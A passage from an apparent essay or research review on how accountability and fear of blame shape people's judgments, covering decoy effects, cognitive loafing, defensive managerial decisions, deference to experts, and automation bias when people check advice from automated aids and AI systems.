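Another study with 100 students suggests why the two effects might differ. The students thought choosing an option that beat a decoy would attract less criticism and be easier to justify. They also expected less criticism for choosing a middle option, but didn't think it would be easier to justify, and some described people who always choose the middle as "wishy washy".

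Simonson also asked 21 graduate students to think aloud while they chose. One, who had rated a supermarket's distance as much more important than its variety (10 against 4), first picked the nearest supermarket. The student then noticed that the one with the most variety was better than a third on both counts, and switched to it. Students talked for longer than usual in 69 per cent of cases when they chose an option that beat a decoy without first naming one attribute as more important, compared with 18 per cent when they chose an option that didn't beat one. These figures make it hard to attribute the attraction effect to a lack of thought, but they don't show that thinking causes it, because a difficult choice may both take longer and send people looking for reasons.

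### Justifying a choice to oneself

A later experiment raises the possibility that people accept weaker reasons when they have to convince someone else. In *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013) asked 242 business students to choose between jobs or job candidates. Some expected a graduate student to evaluate a written explanation of their choice. Others read a reminder that they might regret their choice.

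Of the students who read neither instruction, 68 per cent chose the option that the decoy favoured, compared with 76 per cent of accountable students and 41 per cent of those who had read about regret. The difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance. In their written explanations, 38 per cent of accountable students pointed out that the decoy was worse than the option it favoured, compared with 15 per cent of those given neither instruction. Of the 53 students in the experiment who made this point, 52 chose the favoured option.

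Students were more likely to choose the favoured option if they said they had thought about justifying their choice to someone else, and less likely if they said they had thought about justifying it to themselves. Connolly and colleagues conclude that an argument that seems good enough for a stranger may fail when people examine it for their own benefit. However, the students answered these questions and wrote their explanations after choosing, so they may have been making sense of decisions they had reached in some other way. Only 49 per cent of the accountable students said they had expected to explain themselves, so this was also a weak test of accountability.

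The two decoy experiments expose a problem with Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, which fit both results even though the results differ. The option that beats a decoy is easy to defend, so accountability should strengthen the attraction effect, as Simonson found. But Connolly and colleagues point out that people may also not know the rule that a beaten option is irrelevant. In that case accountability should have no effect, which is closer to their own result.

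The attraction effect may also matter less in shops than in experiments. *The Limits of Attraction* notes that people buying a television usually look at the pictures on the screens instead of comparing a quality score of 7.3 for $390 with one of 8.8 for $610. Its authors knew of only five studies that had found the effect with less artificial options. Scores make it obvious that one option beats another, which gives people an argument they can use to justify their choice. A hiring committee that ranks candidates in a table of scores is closer to the experiments than a shopper is.

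### Employees who know what their boss respects

Simonson's students had to guess what their class would approve of, whereas employees usually know what their department respects. For *Do the Right Thing* (1999), Brown simulated an advertising meeting. Agency staff first judged 12 advertisements privately, then saw consumer research and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Brown used regression to estimate how much weight each person gave to the research and to their own first judgment.

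Compared with unaccountable colleagues in the same department, accountable account managers and researchers gave the research more weight, and accountable creative staff gave it less. Each group moved towards its own department's style. If accountability simply made people more careful with evidence, both groups should have moved in the same direction. Lerner and Tetlock's condition about which answer looks harder to defend therefore has to specify the audience, because the same answer can be easy to defend in one department and hard to defend in another.

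One effect of accountability in Brown's study looks like an improvement. Accountable staff relied more on their own judgment when the research was a poor guide to consumers' reactions. The students who read about Robert's tennis didn't distinguish useful from useless information in this way. Advertising staff may be better at recognising useless information because they see so much market research.

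Accountable staff were also more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate, but Tetlock and Boettger's accountable students became less confident. In *The role of complex thought in clinical prediction*, Ruscio found that accountability improved how people handled confidence under some conditions but was unrelated to the accuracy of their predictions. So a director who questions the manager about the warehouse can't learn much from how sure the manager sounds.

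Occupation may matter in ways that the conditions don't predict. J. Edward Russo and colleagues studied how professionals distort new information to favour whichever option is currently ahead. According to INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest – Sometimes – Says Study of Two Professions* (2000), accountability reduced this bias only to a limited extent among salespeople and not among auditors, although it seems like a bias that closer attention should reduce. Auditors already have to justify their conclusions at work, so one more request may have made little difference.

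### Grading one's own work

People tend to rate their own work and abilities too highly, a tendency psychologists call self-enhancement. In the essay experiment described earlier, Sedikides and colleagues found that students gave themselves lower grades when they had to defend those grades under their own names. The researchers used their other experiments to study why.

In one of these, 82 students graded themselves, expecting the grades to go either to a graduate student who had won writing awards or to a pupil in the last year of high school. Those who had to defend their grades averaged just under a B, while the others averaged between a B+ and an A−. Students graded themselves lower for the expert, but having to defend the grades lowered them by about as much for either reader, so deference to an expert can't explain the effect.

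In another experiment, with 115 students, some were told that their essay's reader was very judgmental and would examine every sentence, and others that the reader never judged anyone. Students gave themselves lower grades only when they had to defend those grades to the judgmental reader. They averaged 6.37 on an 11-point scale, compared with 7.78 for students who had to defend their grades to the relaxed reader and 8.08 for those who knew the judgmental reader would see their essays but didn't have to defend their grades.

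Sedikides and colleagues explain this by saying that people who expect to be evaluated focus on their own weaknesses. Students with the judgmental reader did report thinking more about their faults as writers, at 4.47 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.65 for the others. But they reported this after grading themselves, so the low grades may have made them think about their faults. The reports also didn't match the pattern of the grades, since the judgmental reader increased students' attention to their faults whether or not they had to defend themselves, but lowered grades only when they did.

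The result fits Lerner and Tetlock's conditions well. A student can notice the flaws in her essay without special training if she is willing to look again, and a modest grade is easy to defend. The experiments show that accountability lowered grades, but they don't show that it made them more accurate, because the researchers didn't compare the grades with an independent assessment of the essays. If students generally overrate their work, lower grades will be more accurate on average. But a student who gives her excellent essay a B because she dreads the conversation has made her grade less accurate.

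Sedikides and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether students privately thought less of their essays or only wanted to seem modest. The modest grade was also the safe one, so students would have lowered their grades whether they had reread their essays critically or only wanted to avoid an argument. To separate these explanations, researchers could give students an independent reason to think their essays were excellent, then see whether those who had to defend their grades would still give themselves an A.

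## Why do people think less when someone else has already judged, and is that a mistake?

Most participants in the experiments so far had to reach a judgment alone. At work, people often face a question that colleagues are also answering or that an adviser has already answered. People tend to think less about these questions, and sometimes that is the right choice.

### Sharing a judgment

People pull less hard on a rope when others are pulling with them, and each person's effort falls further as the group grows. Psychologists call this social loafing. According to the review *Making better decisions in groups*, people are more likely to loaf when they believe that nobody can identify their contribution, that the group can do without it, or that others will free-ride on it.

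Petty, Harkins and Williams (1980) tested whether people also loaf when the work is thinking. They asked students to evaluate strong or weak material, and led some to believe they were solely responsible for the evaluation and others that they shared it with a group. Students who thought they were solely responsible rated the strong material higher and the weak material lower than the group members did. So sharing the task made ratings depend less on the quality of the material, without making them kinder or harsher overall. This is better evidence of reduced scrutiny than asking people how hard they tried, because someone who has only skimmed a text will have trouble telling whether its arguments are weak.

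In two experiments with 23 and 41 participants, Weldon and Gargano (*Cognitive effort in additive task groups*, 1985) had people rate options described by several attributes, as a job might be described by its pay, hours and location. Some participants were the only judge and others were one of several. The researchers fitted a linear model to each person's ratings, treating each rating as a weighted sum of the attributes. Sole judges used more of the information, and the model predicted their ratings better.

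A person's ratings can be hard to predict because she is careless or because she combines the attributes in a way that a weighted sum can't capture, such as caring about the commute only when the pay is low. The finding that people who shared responsibility used less of the information is therefore more convincing than the finding about predictability. The samples were also small, and an experiment with 20 people in each group reliably detects only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

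In a 1988 paper, Weldon and Gargano used the term cognitive loafing for putting less mental effort into a judgment because others share responsibility for it. Their participants judged either alone or as one of several, and some expected to have to explain their judgments. Sharing responsibility reduced effort among those who didn't expect to explain themselves, but accountability offset much of this loss.

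This result helps show which of the three beliefs matters. The experimenters made people accountable but kept the other judges, so the group needed each person's effort no more than before. People still worked harder, which suggests that they had been loafing at least partly because nobody would trace a careless rating to them. But they may also have worked harder because expecting to explain a judgment made the task seem more important.

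Loafing can be considerable in longer tasks too. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* found that individual effort was roughly 30 per cent lower in the largest groups than among people working independently. The researchers calculated effort by multiplying the number of times a person took each type of action by the average time that action took. This gave no credit for thinking unusually long before acting, so the figure reflects how much people did and is weak evidence of how hard they thought.

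Participants in the loafing experiments knew that other people were judging the same material, but they didn't see those judgments and so couldn't use them as evidence about the right answer. The manager, however, can see her consultant's recommendation, and if he is competent, it is some evidence about whether the warehouse should close.

### Taking advice to share responsibility

In *Taking Advice* (1997), Harvey and Fischer asked why people take advice. They gave people low, medium or high levels of training in a judgment task in which some judgments mattered more than others. In a test session, they stopped giving participants feedback and offered them advice instead.

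Even experienced judges took some advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer attributed to a reluctance to reject help completely. All judges took more advice from people with more experience than they had, and the amount depended on the size of that gap. People who want to improve their judgments should do this. Experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments. Harvey and Fischer concluded that these judges were sharing responsibility when a mistake would have serious consequences.

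The last conclusion is an inference from behaviour, and that behaviour has another possible explanation. A person who cares only about being right also has more reason to seek a second opinion when more is at stake. Averaging two people's estimates partly cancels their errors, so even an adviser with slightly less experience can improve an important judgment. In experiments on advice, people usually give their own first opinion too much weight, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. If the experienced judges did this on the less important judgments, then taking twice as much advice on the important ones may have brought them closer to the best use of it.

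Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, describe managers who hire a consulting firm after they have made up their minds. They want an external justification, so that they can blame the firm if the decision fails. The firm's advice can't have replaced the managers' own thinking, because they had finished thinking before they asked for it.

### Choosing the second-best option on purpose

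Artinger and colleagues call this a defensive decision, in which a manager deliberately chooses an option because it protects her, although she believes another is best for the organisation. They surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration and asked how many of their 10 most important decisions in the past 12 months had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. Eighty per cent reported at least one, and 17 per cent said that at least half of their decisions were defensive.

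The researchers consider these figures conservative because people underreport defensive decisions, and because superiors who feared embarrassing answers may not have passed the invitation to their subordinates. But the question began by telling managers that defensive decisions are frequent in organisations, which makes them easier to admit to and may also have encouraged managers to find some. A "defensive component" is also a looser standard than the definition of a defensive decision. A manager might have counted a decision in which she chose the option she thought was best and was glad it was also safe.

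Of the 298 relevant examples managers gave of protecting themselves, 35 per cent were about avoiding conflict and 19 per cent about giving in to pressure from superiors. One manager kept a senior colleague whom he was confident he should move, and said that parts of the service had stalled for 16 months as a result. Another gave a job to an internal applicant because superiors wanted it, although an external one was better qualified. He had compared the candidates and knew which one he preferred, so conforming didn't save him any thought. His decision therefore differs from the acceptability heuristic, although it looks the same from the outside.

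The survey is good evidence that fear of blame affects what managers choose, but only 3 per cent of the examples were about a lack of information, so it is poor evidence that fear makes them check less. A defensive decision in the strict sense even requires some scrutiny, because a manager can't knowingly reject the best option without first working out which one it is.

Managers reported fewer defensive decisions if their team treated failures as something to learn from instead of looking for a culprit. The correlation was −.31, so differences in how teams handle failure account for about a tenth of the variation in defensive decisions. Both answers came from the same questionnaire, so a manager who was unhappy at work may have described both her team and her decisions more negatively. Some managers blamed politics for defensive decisions, but managers whose work was directly influenced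 by the elected local government reported no more of them than other managers did. Artinger and colleagues suggest that managers may have used politics as a scapegoat.

*Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) offers causal evidence from a later experiment, in which 315 managers in a large organisation responded to scenarios. The scenarios varied whether the team was psychologically safe, meaning that people can admit mistakes without fear of punishment or embarrassment, and whether the leader was authentic. Managers made more defensive decisions when both were missing. An authentic leader made up for a lack of safety but brought no further benefit in a team that was already safe. In what they call a first estimate, the researchers put the opportunities lost through defensive decisions at 10.8 per cent of the organisation's annual revenue. That figure depends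 on valuing things the organisation never did. The decisions in the experiment were also hypothetical, and managers may decide more or less defensively when their own jobs are at stake.

### Two reasons not to check

A manager may accept a consultant's recommendation without checking it because she thinks he is probably right, or because she thinks nobody will blame her if he is wrong. Her behaviour can look the same in both cases, but her employer should worry much more about the second.

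A simple model makes the difference clearer. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it doesn't describe how people actually calculate. Suppose the manager checks a recommendation only if

c < p × d × b × L

Here c is the cost of checking, p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, and d is the chance that a check would find the error. L is the loss if the error gets through, and b is the share of this loss that the manager bears herself, through her bonus, reputation or job.

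Let the cost of checking, c, be $3,000 and the loss from an error, L, be $100,000. If the consultant is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a check finds half of his errors, and the manager bears the whole loss, then checking is worth 0.10 × 0.5 × 1 × $100,000 = $5,000 to her. This is more than the $3,000 cost, so she checks.

If the consultant is wrong only 4 per cent of the time, each check costs the company 3 and saves it 2 on average. The manager stops checking, and the company is better off. With these numbers, checking costs more than it saves when the error rate is below 6 per cent.

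Suppose the consultant is still wrong 10 per cent of the time, but the manager can pass half of the blame to him, so that b is 0.5. Checking is then worth only 2.5 to her, so she stops. It is still worth 5 to the company, which bears the whole loss, so the company loses 2 on average each time she skips a check. She isn't making a mistake about her own interests. The company has given her a reason to act against its interests, and telling her to think more carefully won't remove that reason.

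The model also shows why Harvey and Fischer's result can't settle why people take advice. More important judgments have a larger L, which increases both the value of being right and the blame for being wrong, so both motives for taking advice get stronger.

People may also loaf in groups because another person's check makes their own less useful. Suppose a colleague will also check the report and will find half of its errors, independently of the manager. The manager's check then helps only when the colleague misses the error, so it is worth 2.5 even if she bears the whole loss. Skipping it is right for her and for the company, provided the colleague does check. If each relies on the other, nobody checks, and the company is no better off than if it had no reviewers.

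Fear of blame can also make people check too much. Artinger and colleagues cite a survey of specialists in Pennsylvania who faced an unusually high risk of lawsuits, in which 93 per cent reported practising defensive medicine, for example by ordering scans that patients didn't need. The figure doesn't describe doctors in general, but the model can explain the behaviour. Suppose a scan costs 3, but someone else pays for it and the doctor loses only time worth 0.2. If the diagnosis has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and the other numbers stay the same, the scan is worth 0.5. The doctor orders it, and the patient or insurer pays six times what it is worth.

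An organisation that blames people less should therefore get fewer defensive decisions, but it also lowers b, and with it the reason to check. *How safe is too safe?* similarly suggests that when people feel extremely safe psychologically and accountability is weak, they may prepare less and rely on others to improve their work. It cites a meta-analysis of social loafing in which a reduced chance of being evaluated was one of the most consistent predictors of lower effort. The prediction is reasonable given that research, but it concerns extreme cases, and Artinger and colleagues worry about teams with the opposite problem. They recommend a form of process accountability, under which a manager would still have to answer for a report she never read.

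### When is it rational to rely on someone else?

John Locke wrote in the seventeenth century that holding other people's opinions doesn't make us any more knowledgeable, even if they happen to be true. On this view, a manager who accepts that a warehouse should close because a consultant thinks so has at best adopted his opinion. To know that it should close, she would have to understand his reasons.

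The philosopher John Hardwig attacked this view in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985). Suppose an expert's research has given him good reasons for a belief. A layperson hasn't done the research and might not understand it, but she has good reasons to think that the expert has done it. Hardwig argues that she can then rationally share his belief without having his evidence. Otherwise, most of what people believe about medicine, history or the climate would be irrational, since hardly anybody has examined the evidence for more than a tiny part of it.

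Scientists also rely on work they haven't checked themselves. Hardwig discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom had the time or the expertise to do all the work. If each of them could know only what they had personally verified, nobody would know the paper's result. Hardwig thinks we should either accept that people can know things without having the evidence, or say that the group knows something that none of its members knows.

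He goes further and argues that thinking for oneself can be less rational than deferring to an expert. A layperson who insists on judging the matter herself replaces a better judgment with a worse one. If the expert's reasons don't convince her, the most likely explanation is that she lacks the training to appreciate them.

The model's results support his view in such cases. If the manager knows nothing about structural engineering and would find only 5 per cent of the errors in an engineer's report, checking it is worth 0.5, even with an error rate of 10 per cent. She might also reject advice that was right. Suppose she would find half of the errors but wrongly reject 5 per cent of good recommendations, losing 50 each time. Since 90 per cent of recommendations are good, she would lose 0.9 × 0.05 × 50 = 2.25 on average. This reduces the benefit of checking from 5 to 2.75, which is less than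 the cost of checking.

A critic could still object that Hardwig's argument applies only when the layperson has good reasons to think the expert has good reasons. Someone has to establish that the expert is reliable, which is hard for a person who can't judge the expert's work. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), Alvin Goldman considers the evidence a layperson can use to choose between two experts who disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, and their credentials, interests and track records. Each of these can mislead. For example, a second consultant's agreement with the first adds very little evidence if he simply trusted the first one's report.

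I think this is the strongest reply

 to Hardwig, because it leaves dependence on experts intact and asks only what the dependence rests on. A famous name gives the manager a defence, but it doesn't give her the premise that Hardwig's argument needs. She also isn't a layperson about everything in the report. She may be unable to judge the engineer's view of the roof and perfectly able to see that someone has counted the rent twice.

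Her estimate of the consultant's error rate is often little more than a guess. If she has accepted 20 of his reports without checking them, and never learned how the closures turned out, she knows no more about his reliability than she did at the start. If her checks find half of all errors, even 20 checks that found nothing would be statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 28 per cent. In the model, whether she should check depends on whether the rate is 4 or 10 per cent, and she can't tell which from her own experience with him. She needs records from many more cases, but has little reason to ask for them if she can blame the consultant.

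The error rate may also depend on whether anyone checks. A consultant who learns that his clients read only the title has less reason to be careful with the freight costs, so trusting him can become a mistake even if it was sensible at first.

### How to tell the two explanations apart

An experiment would have to vary the adviser's reliability and the participant's share of the loss separately. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* comes close to varying the second. In this randomised experiment, clinicians made diagnoses with an AI system's help under different divisions of responsibility. Initial accuracy didn't differ reliably between the groups. But clinicians who shared responsibility, either equally or in a proportion that varied, agreed with the AI more and adjusted their diagnoses more than clinicians who bore full responsibility.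 They also reported a lower mental load.

The blame explanation predicts this. It also fits the prediction in *Lean back or lean in?*, a paper on human-robot teams, that people will loaf when nobody can attribute a shared result to a particular member. However, agreeing with the AI is an improvement when the AI is right, so more agreement doesn't by itself show less scrutiny. An equal division of responsibility may also suggest to clinicians that the AI is about as competent as they are, which would lead them to trust it more even if they gave no thought to blame.

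A better test would tell participants the adviser's true error rate, 4 or 10 per cent, based on a long record. The experimenters would then draw lots in front of each participant to decide whether she pays for all of any loss or half of it, so that her share can't be a hint about the adviser's quality. Before each decision, she would state the highest price she would pay to check the recommendation. With the other numbers from the model, the predictions are:

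| Adviser's error rate and participant's share of the loss | Considers both | Considers only reliability | Considers only blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent, whole loss | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 per cent, half the loss | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 per cent, whole loss | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 per cent, half the loss | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

The prices in the column for people who consider only reliability are calculated as if those people always bore the whole loss, and the prices in the blame column as if people treated every adviser as wrong 10 per cent of the time. Real participants won't match these prices exactly, so the differences between rows matter more than the amounts. The experimenters should also plant errors in some recommendations and let people carry out the checks they pay for. Otherwise they would learn how much people will pay for a check, but not whether those who pay read the documents carefully.

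Money is only a stand-in for blame, which at work usually means a bad review or an awkward meeting. A second version could therefore keep the payments equal and vary the blame. An evaluator would treat the adviser's errors as the participant's own for half of the participants and excuse them for the other half. If people checked less when they expected to be excused, even though the adviser's record was the same, the adviser's reliability couldn't explain the difference.

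## Does accountability make people check automated advice more carefully?

Some experiments with automated advisers come close to the design just described, because they vary whether people have to answer for the machine's mistakes. The most informative ones, from the 1990s, put students and professional pilots in simulated cockpits. The automation was far simpler than a chatbot, but the researchers knew when it was wrong and could see whether people noticed.

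### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias is relying on an automated cue instead of searching for information oneself, so that the automation's mistakes go uncorrected. It produces two kinds of error. Suppose a pilot relies on a display that warns her of faults. She makes an omission error if the oil pressure falls, the display stays blank, and she misses the problem even though the pressure gauge is in front of her. If the display reports an engine fire and she shuts the engine down although every other instrument looks normal, she makes a commission error. She may not have looked at the other instruments, or she may have looked and trusted the display more.

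Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both errors. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. Meanwhile they had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this half that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said that the other instruments were always right. Over 100 events, the aid was silent six times and wrong six times. The averages were:

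| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the six on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. Overrating the aid doesn't explain these errors, because on average the students guessed that its instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent.

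With the aid, students got about 11 more ordinary events right and about six fewer of the 12 faulty ones, so their total score still rose by five points. If they had trusted a less reliable aid just as much, they would have done better without it only once it failed on about one event in five. This estimate treats all errors as equally serious, which would be unrealistic in a real cockpit.

Commission errors also occur with newer systems. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes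 that the size of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and accountability.

### What the students had to justify

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) used a simulated flight of this kind to test whether accountability reduces the two errors. Four groups of students knew before they flew that they would have to justify some aspect of their work, which differed for each group: overall performance, the accuracy of their responses, their response times, or how well they tracked the target. The remaining students didn't expect to justify anything.

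Students who had to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors and checked the aid against the other instruments more often. Those who had to justify their speed or tracking did not show these improvements. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, notes that accountability reduced omission and commission errors and improved overall task performance. The extra checking therefore doesn't seem to have worsened the rest of their work.

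The difference between the groups makes sense because tracking the target needed constant attention. A student whose evaluator cared about tracking had a good reason to watch the target and leave the gauges to the aid. Accountability seems to have changed where students put their effort, and only some of them had a reason to put it into checking the aid.

The experiment also meets Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for accountability to reduce a bias, because closer attention could prevent the errors and the right response was easy to defend. A student who ignored the aid because a gauge contradicted it could point out that the experimenters had said the gauges were never wrong. The manager with the warehouse report rarely has such a good defence. If she rejects a chatbot's recommendation because of a freight figure in an old spreadsheet, her director may ask why she trusted the spreadsheet.

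The researchers traced omission errors to lapses of vigilance, and commission errors partly to overlooking other information and partly to believing that the aid had better judgment. In a separate experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught people about automation bias, which reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. The different causes may explain why training did less than accountability. People who have learned that an aid can be wrong have a reason to question its messages, but when the aid misses an event, there is no message to question, and they will notice the event only if they are already watching the instruments.

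In the same experiment, two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events and follow wrong instructions. Adding a second person is a common safeguard, but research on cognitive loafing suggests it may help little if neither person is individually accountable for the result.

### Pilots who felt accountable

In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) describe parallel accountability experiments with students and professional pilots. The pilots flew a simulator with computerised displays, and making some of them accountable had no significant effect on their performance.

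The researchers then compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it against other cues, and they made fewer errors than the rest.

Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, summarise the research on both populations as showing that people who "perceived themselves as accountable" were less prone to automation bias. Among the pilots, only the feeling of accountability was associated with fewer errors, although the summary could be misread as saying that making people accountable helped in both populations.

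The students who had to justify their accuracy were chosen at random, so they were probably no more careful than the others to begin with. The pilots, however, were not assigned to feel accountable, and those who are careful by habit may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 pilots are careful and check the automation 80 per cent of the time, while the other 50 check it 40 per cent of the time. Forty of the careful pilots and 10 of the others say they feel accountable. The pilots who feel accountable then check 72 per cent of the time on average, and the rest 48 per cent. The gap is 24 percentage points, even though feeling accountable has no effect on anyone in this example.

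Catching a fault could also have made pilots more willing to say that they take responsibility for the automation, rather than the other way around. The researchers also made this comparison after the fact, which makes a chance result more likely. The pilots' accounts of their own thinking weren't very reliable either, as they often remembered seeing cues that they expected but that hadn't been there.

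Accountability may still be useful for pilots even though the manipulation failed. Airlines and regulators already hold pilots to account, so the experimenters' instructions may have added little. The same may have happened with Russo's auditors. Pilots are also much harder to recruit than students, and a small experiment can easily miss a moderate effect. Even if feeling accountable does make pilots check more, an airline would still need a way to produce that feeling, and the instructions in this experiment apparently weren't enough.

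### Later tests with unreliable aids

Researchers did little to follow up these experiments. In the master's thesis *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published studies of accountability in people's work with automation, one of which was the 2000 experiment with students.

The other study was Shah and Bliss's *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017). They asked 52 students to identify targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

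The result suggests that accountability helps most when an aid is poor, which is when checking is most valuable, but the evidence is weak. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 13 students. Comparing two groups that small reliably detects only differences larger than about one standard deviation, so the study could easily miss a smaller one by chance.

Accountable students may also have avoided errors without checking anything. If a target can only be a friend or an enemy, an aid that is right 60 per cent of the time is only slightly better than a coin toss. A student who ignored it and relied on what she saw would lose very little.

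Wilkins tested whether accountability works when no experimenter is present. Forty people played a simulation game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared and in both the player's and the partner's scores. They didn't differ reliably in combined score, perceived workload or how prepared they said they were to justify their decisions.

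Wilkins measured 11 outcomes. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual threshold would be 43 per cent. He found three differences, more than chance would usually produce, but sharing resources probably affects both scores, so these aren't three separate pieces of evidence. The game measured cooperation, and people can cooperate well with a partner whose advice they never check.

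### Reminding people that the decision is theirs

An employer could remind staff that they are responsible for their decisions, which is cheaper than an interview. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested such a reminder on people who selected job applicants with the help of an AI-based dashboard. One group received only general information about the system. Another also learned that the system could make errors, and a third learned that they were responsible for the decision. The researchers measured how intensively people verified the system's recommendations.

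People who knew about possible errors checked more. People who knew that they were responsible did not, which the researchers hadn't expected.

One explanation is that responsibility and accountability differ. Wilkins describes responsibility as an obligation and accountability as a readiness to explain oneself to others. A person can accept that a hiring decision is hers without expecting anyone to ask how she made it.

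The two messages also affect different parts of the previous section's model. A warning about errors raises p, the manager's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, while a reminder of responsibility should raise b, her share of the loss. But if nobody will trace a bad hire to her, the reminder doesn't change b.

Kupfer and colleagues also found that participants who checked more chose better-suited applicants. As with the pilots, this is a correlation, and conscientious people may both check more and choose better. The group that knew about errors rated its own decisions more highly, but confidence is poor evidence that a decision was right.

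More recent experiments also support warnings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that they made people less likely to take on an AI system's biases. Warnings are easy to combine with accountability, which gives people who have been alerted to possible errors a reason to care whether they find any.

### When an algorithm is easier to defend

People in the cockpit experiments could defend a decision to overrule the aid, but in an office, following the algorithm may be the safer choice. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) studied this possibility with house prices in a working paper, *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*.

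Participants imagined owning a house and estimated its value from photographs, basic facts and the prices of similar properties. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell, which the researchers call an operating decision. Others had to report it on a small business loan application. The researchers expected people making this reporting decision to feel more accountable because someone else would review their estimate.

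Participants then received an estimate from either an algorithm or a human estate agent and could revise their own. The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is usually

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

For example, a participant who starts at $300,000, receives advice of $340,000 and settles on $330,000 has moved three quarters of the way to the advice, so the weight is 0.75.

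When participants knew nothing about the adviser's accuracy, they relied on the algorithm more for reporting decisions than for operating decisions. The researchers had not formally predicted this difference, but they suggest that people want to look objective to whoever reads the report, and that an algorithm seems less biased than a person. In a further experiment with reporting decisions, they gave some participants the goal of being objective and others the goal of being accurate. Those with the goal of objectivity more strongly preferred the algorithm to the human adviser.

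Some participants also learned that their adviser had a high but imperfect accuracy rate. For operating decisions, this increased reliance on both the human and the algorithm. For reporting decisions, it increased reliance on the human but had much less effect on reliance on the algorithm. Aghazadeh and colleagues think that people who expect scrutiny pay more attention to the errors that an imperfect rate implies, and forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a human's.

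If this interpretation is right, accountability made people rely more on an algorithm when they knew nothing about its errors, and made them more critical of it when they knew how often it was wrong. An employer who wants staff to question an algorithm would then need to ask them to justify their decisions and also tell them how often the algorithm is wrong.

But the experiment didn't vary accountability alone. A loan applicant may want the house to look valuable, while someone deciding whether to sell has more reason to want an accurate estimate. The weight of advice also measures only how far people moved toward the advice, not whether they checked it first.

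### Few direct tests with current AI

Researchers have published few experiments since 2025 that directly vary whether people must justify their use of AI advice. They have more often varied what people stand to gain or lose. Haduong and Smith (2024) found in *Raising the Stakes* that performance pressure improved decisions made with AI advice, and *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that paying people for accuracy made them seek AI advice less. Neither treatment requires people to justify their decisions to anyone.

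The experiment with clinicians in the previous section comes closer, because it varied how they shared responsibility with an AI system.

Two experiments from 2025 varied whether someone else could see how much people relied on AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers on an online job platform made a first choice, saw an AI recommendation and then gave a final answer. When a human resources evaluator could see their reliance on the AI, they relied on it less. The difference was equivalent to overruling 14 per cent of the recommendations that the other workers had accepted.

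*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) also found that image concerns made people use AI recommendations less. They rejected good advice in favour of their own judgment and so gave fewer correct answers, although they were paid for correct ones.

The clinicians agreed with the AI more when they shared responsibility, and people in these two experiments followed it less when their image was at stake. Both results could occur without any change in how carefully people checked the AI's advice. If an observer can see only whether workers followed the AI, the workers have a reason to look independent, and they can do so by rejecting recommendations at random, including good ones.

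An experiment now under way, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, may give a more direct answer. According to its registration, participants forecast demand for a product, some of them with an AI tool. The researchers separately vary trust in the tool and accountability for its errors, which should help them distinguish people who accept advice because they believe it from people who accept it because they won't be blamed if it's wrong. The trial began in October 2025 and is due to end in December 2027.

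It would also help to know which advice people reject. *The extended hollowed mind*, an article on knowledge and AI, calls for experiments that vary accountability and plant errors in an AI's suggestions. Researchers would measure how many of these errors people correct, how long they spend checking, and how good the sources they consult are. Such an experiment could distinguish people who check AI advice carefully from those who are merely reluctant to use AI.

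### What people should have to answer for

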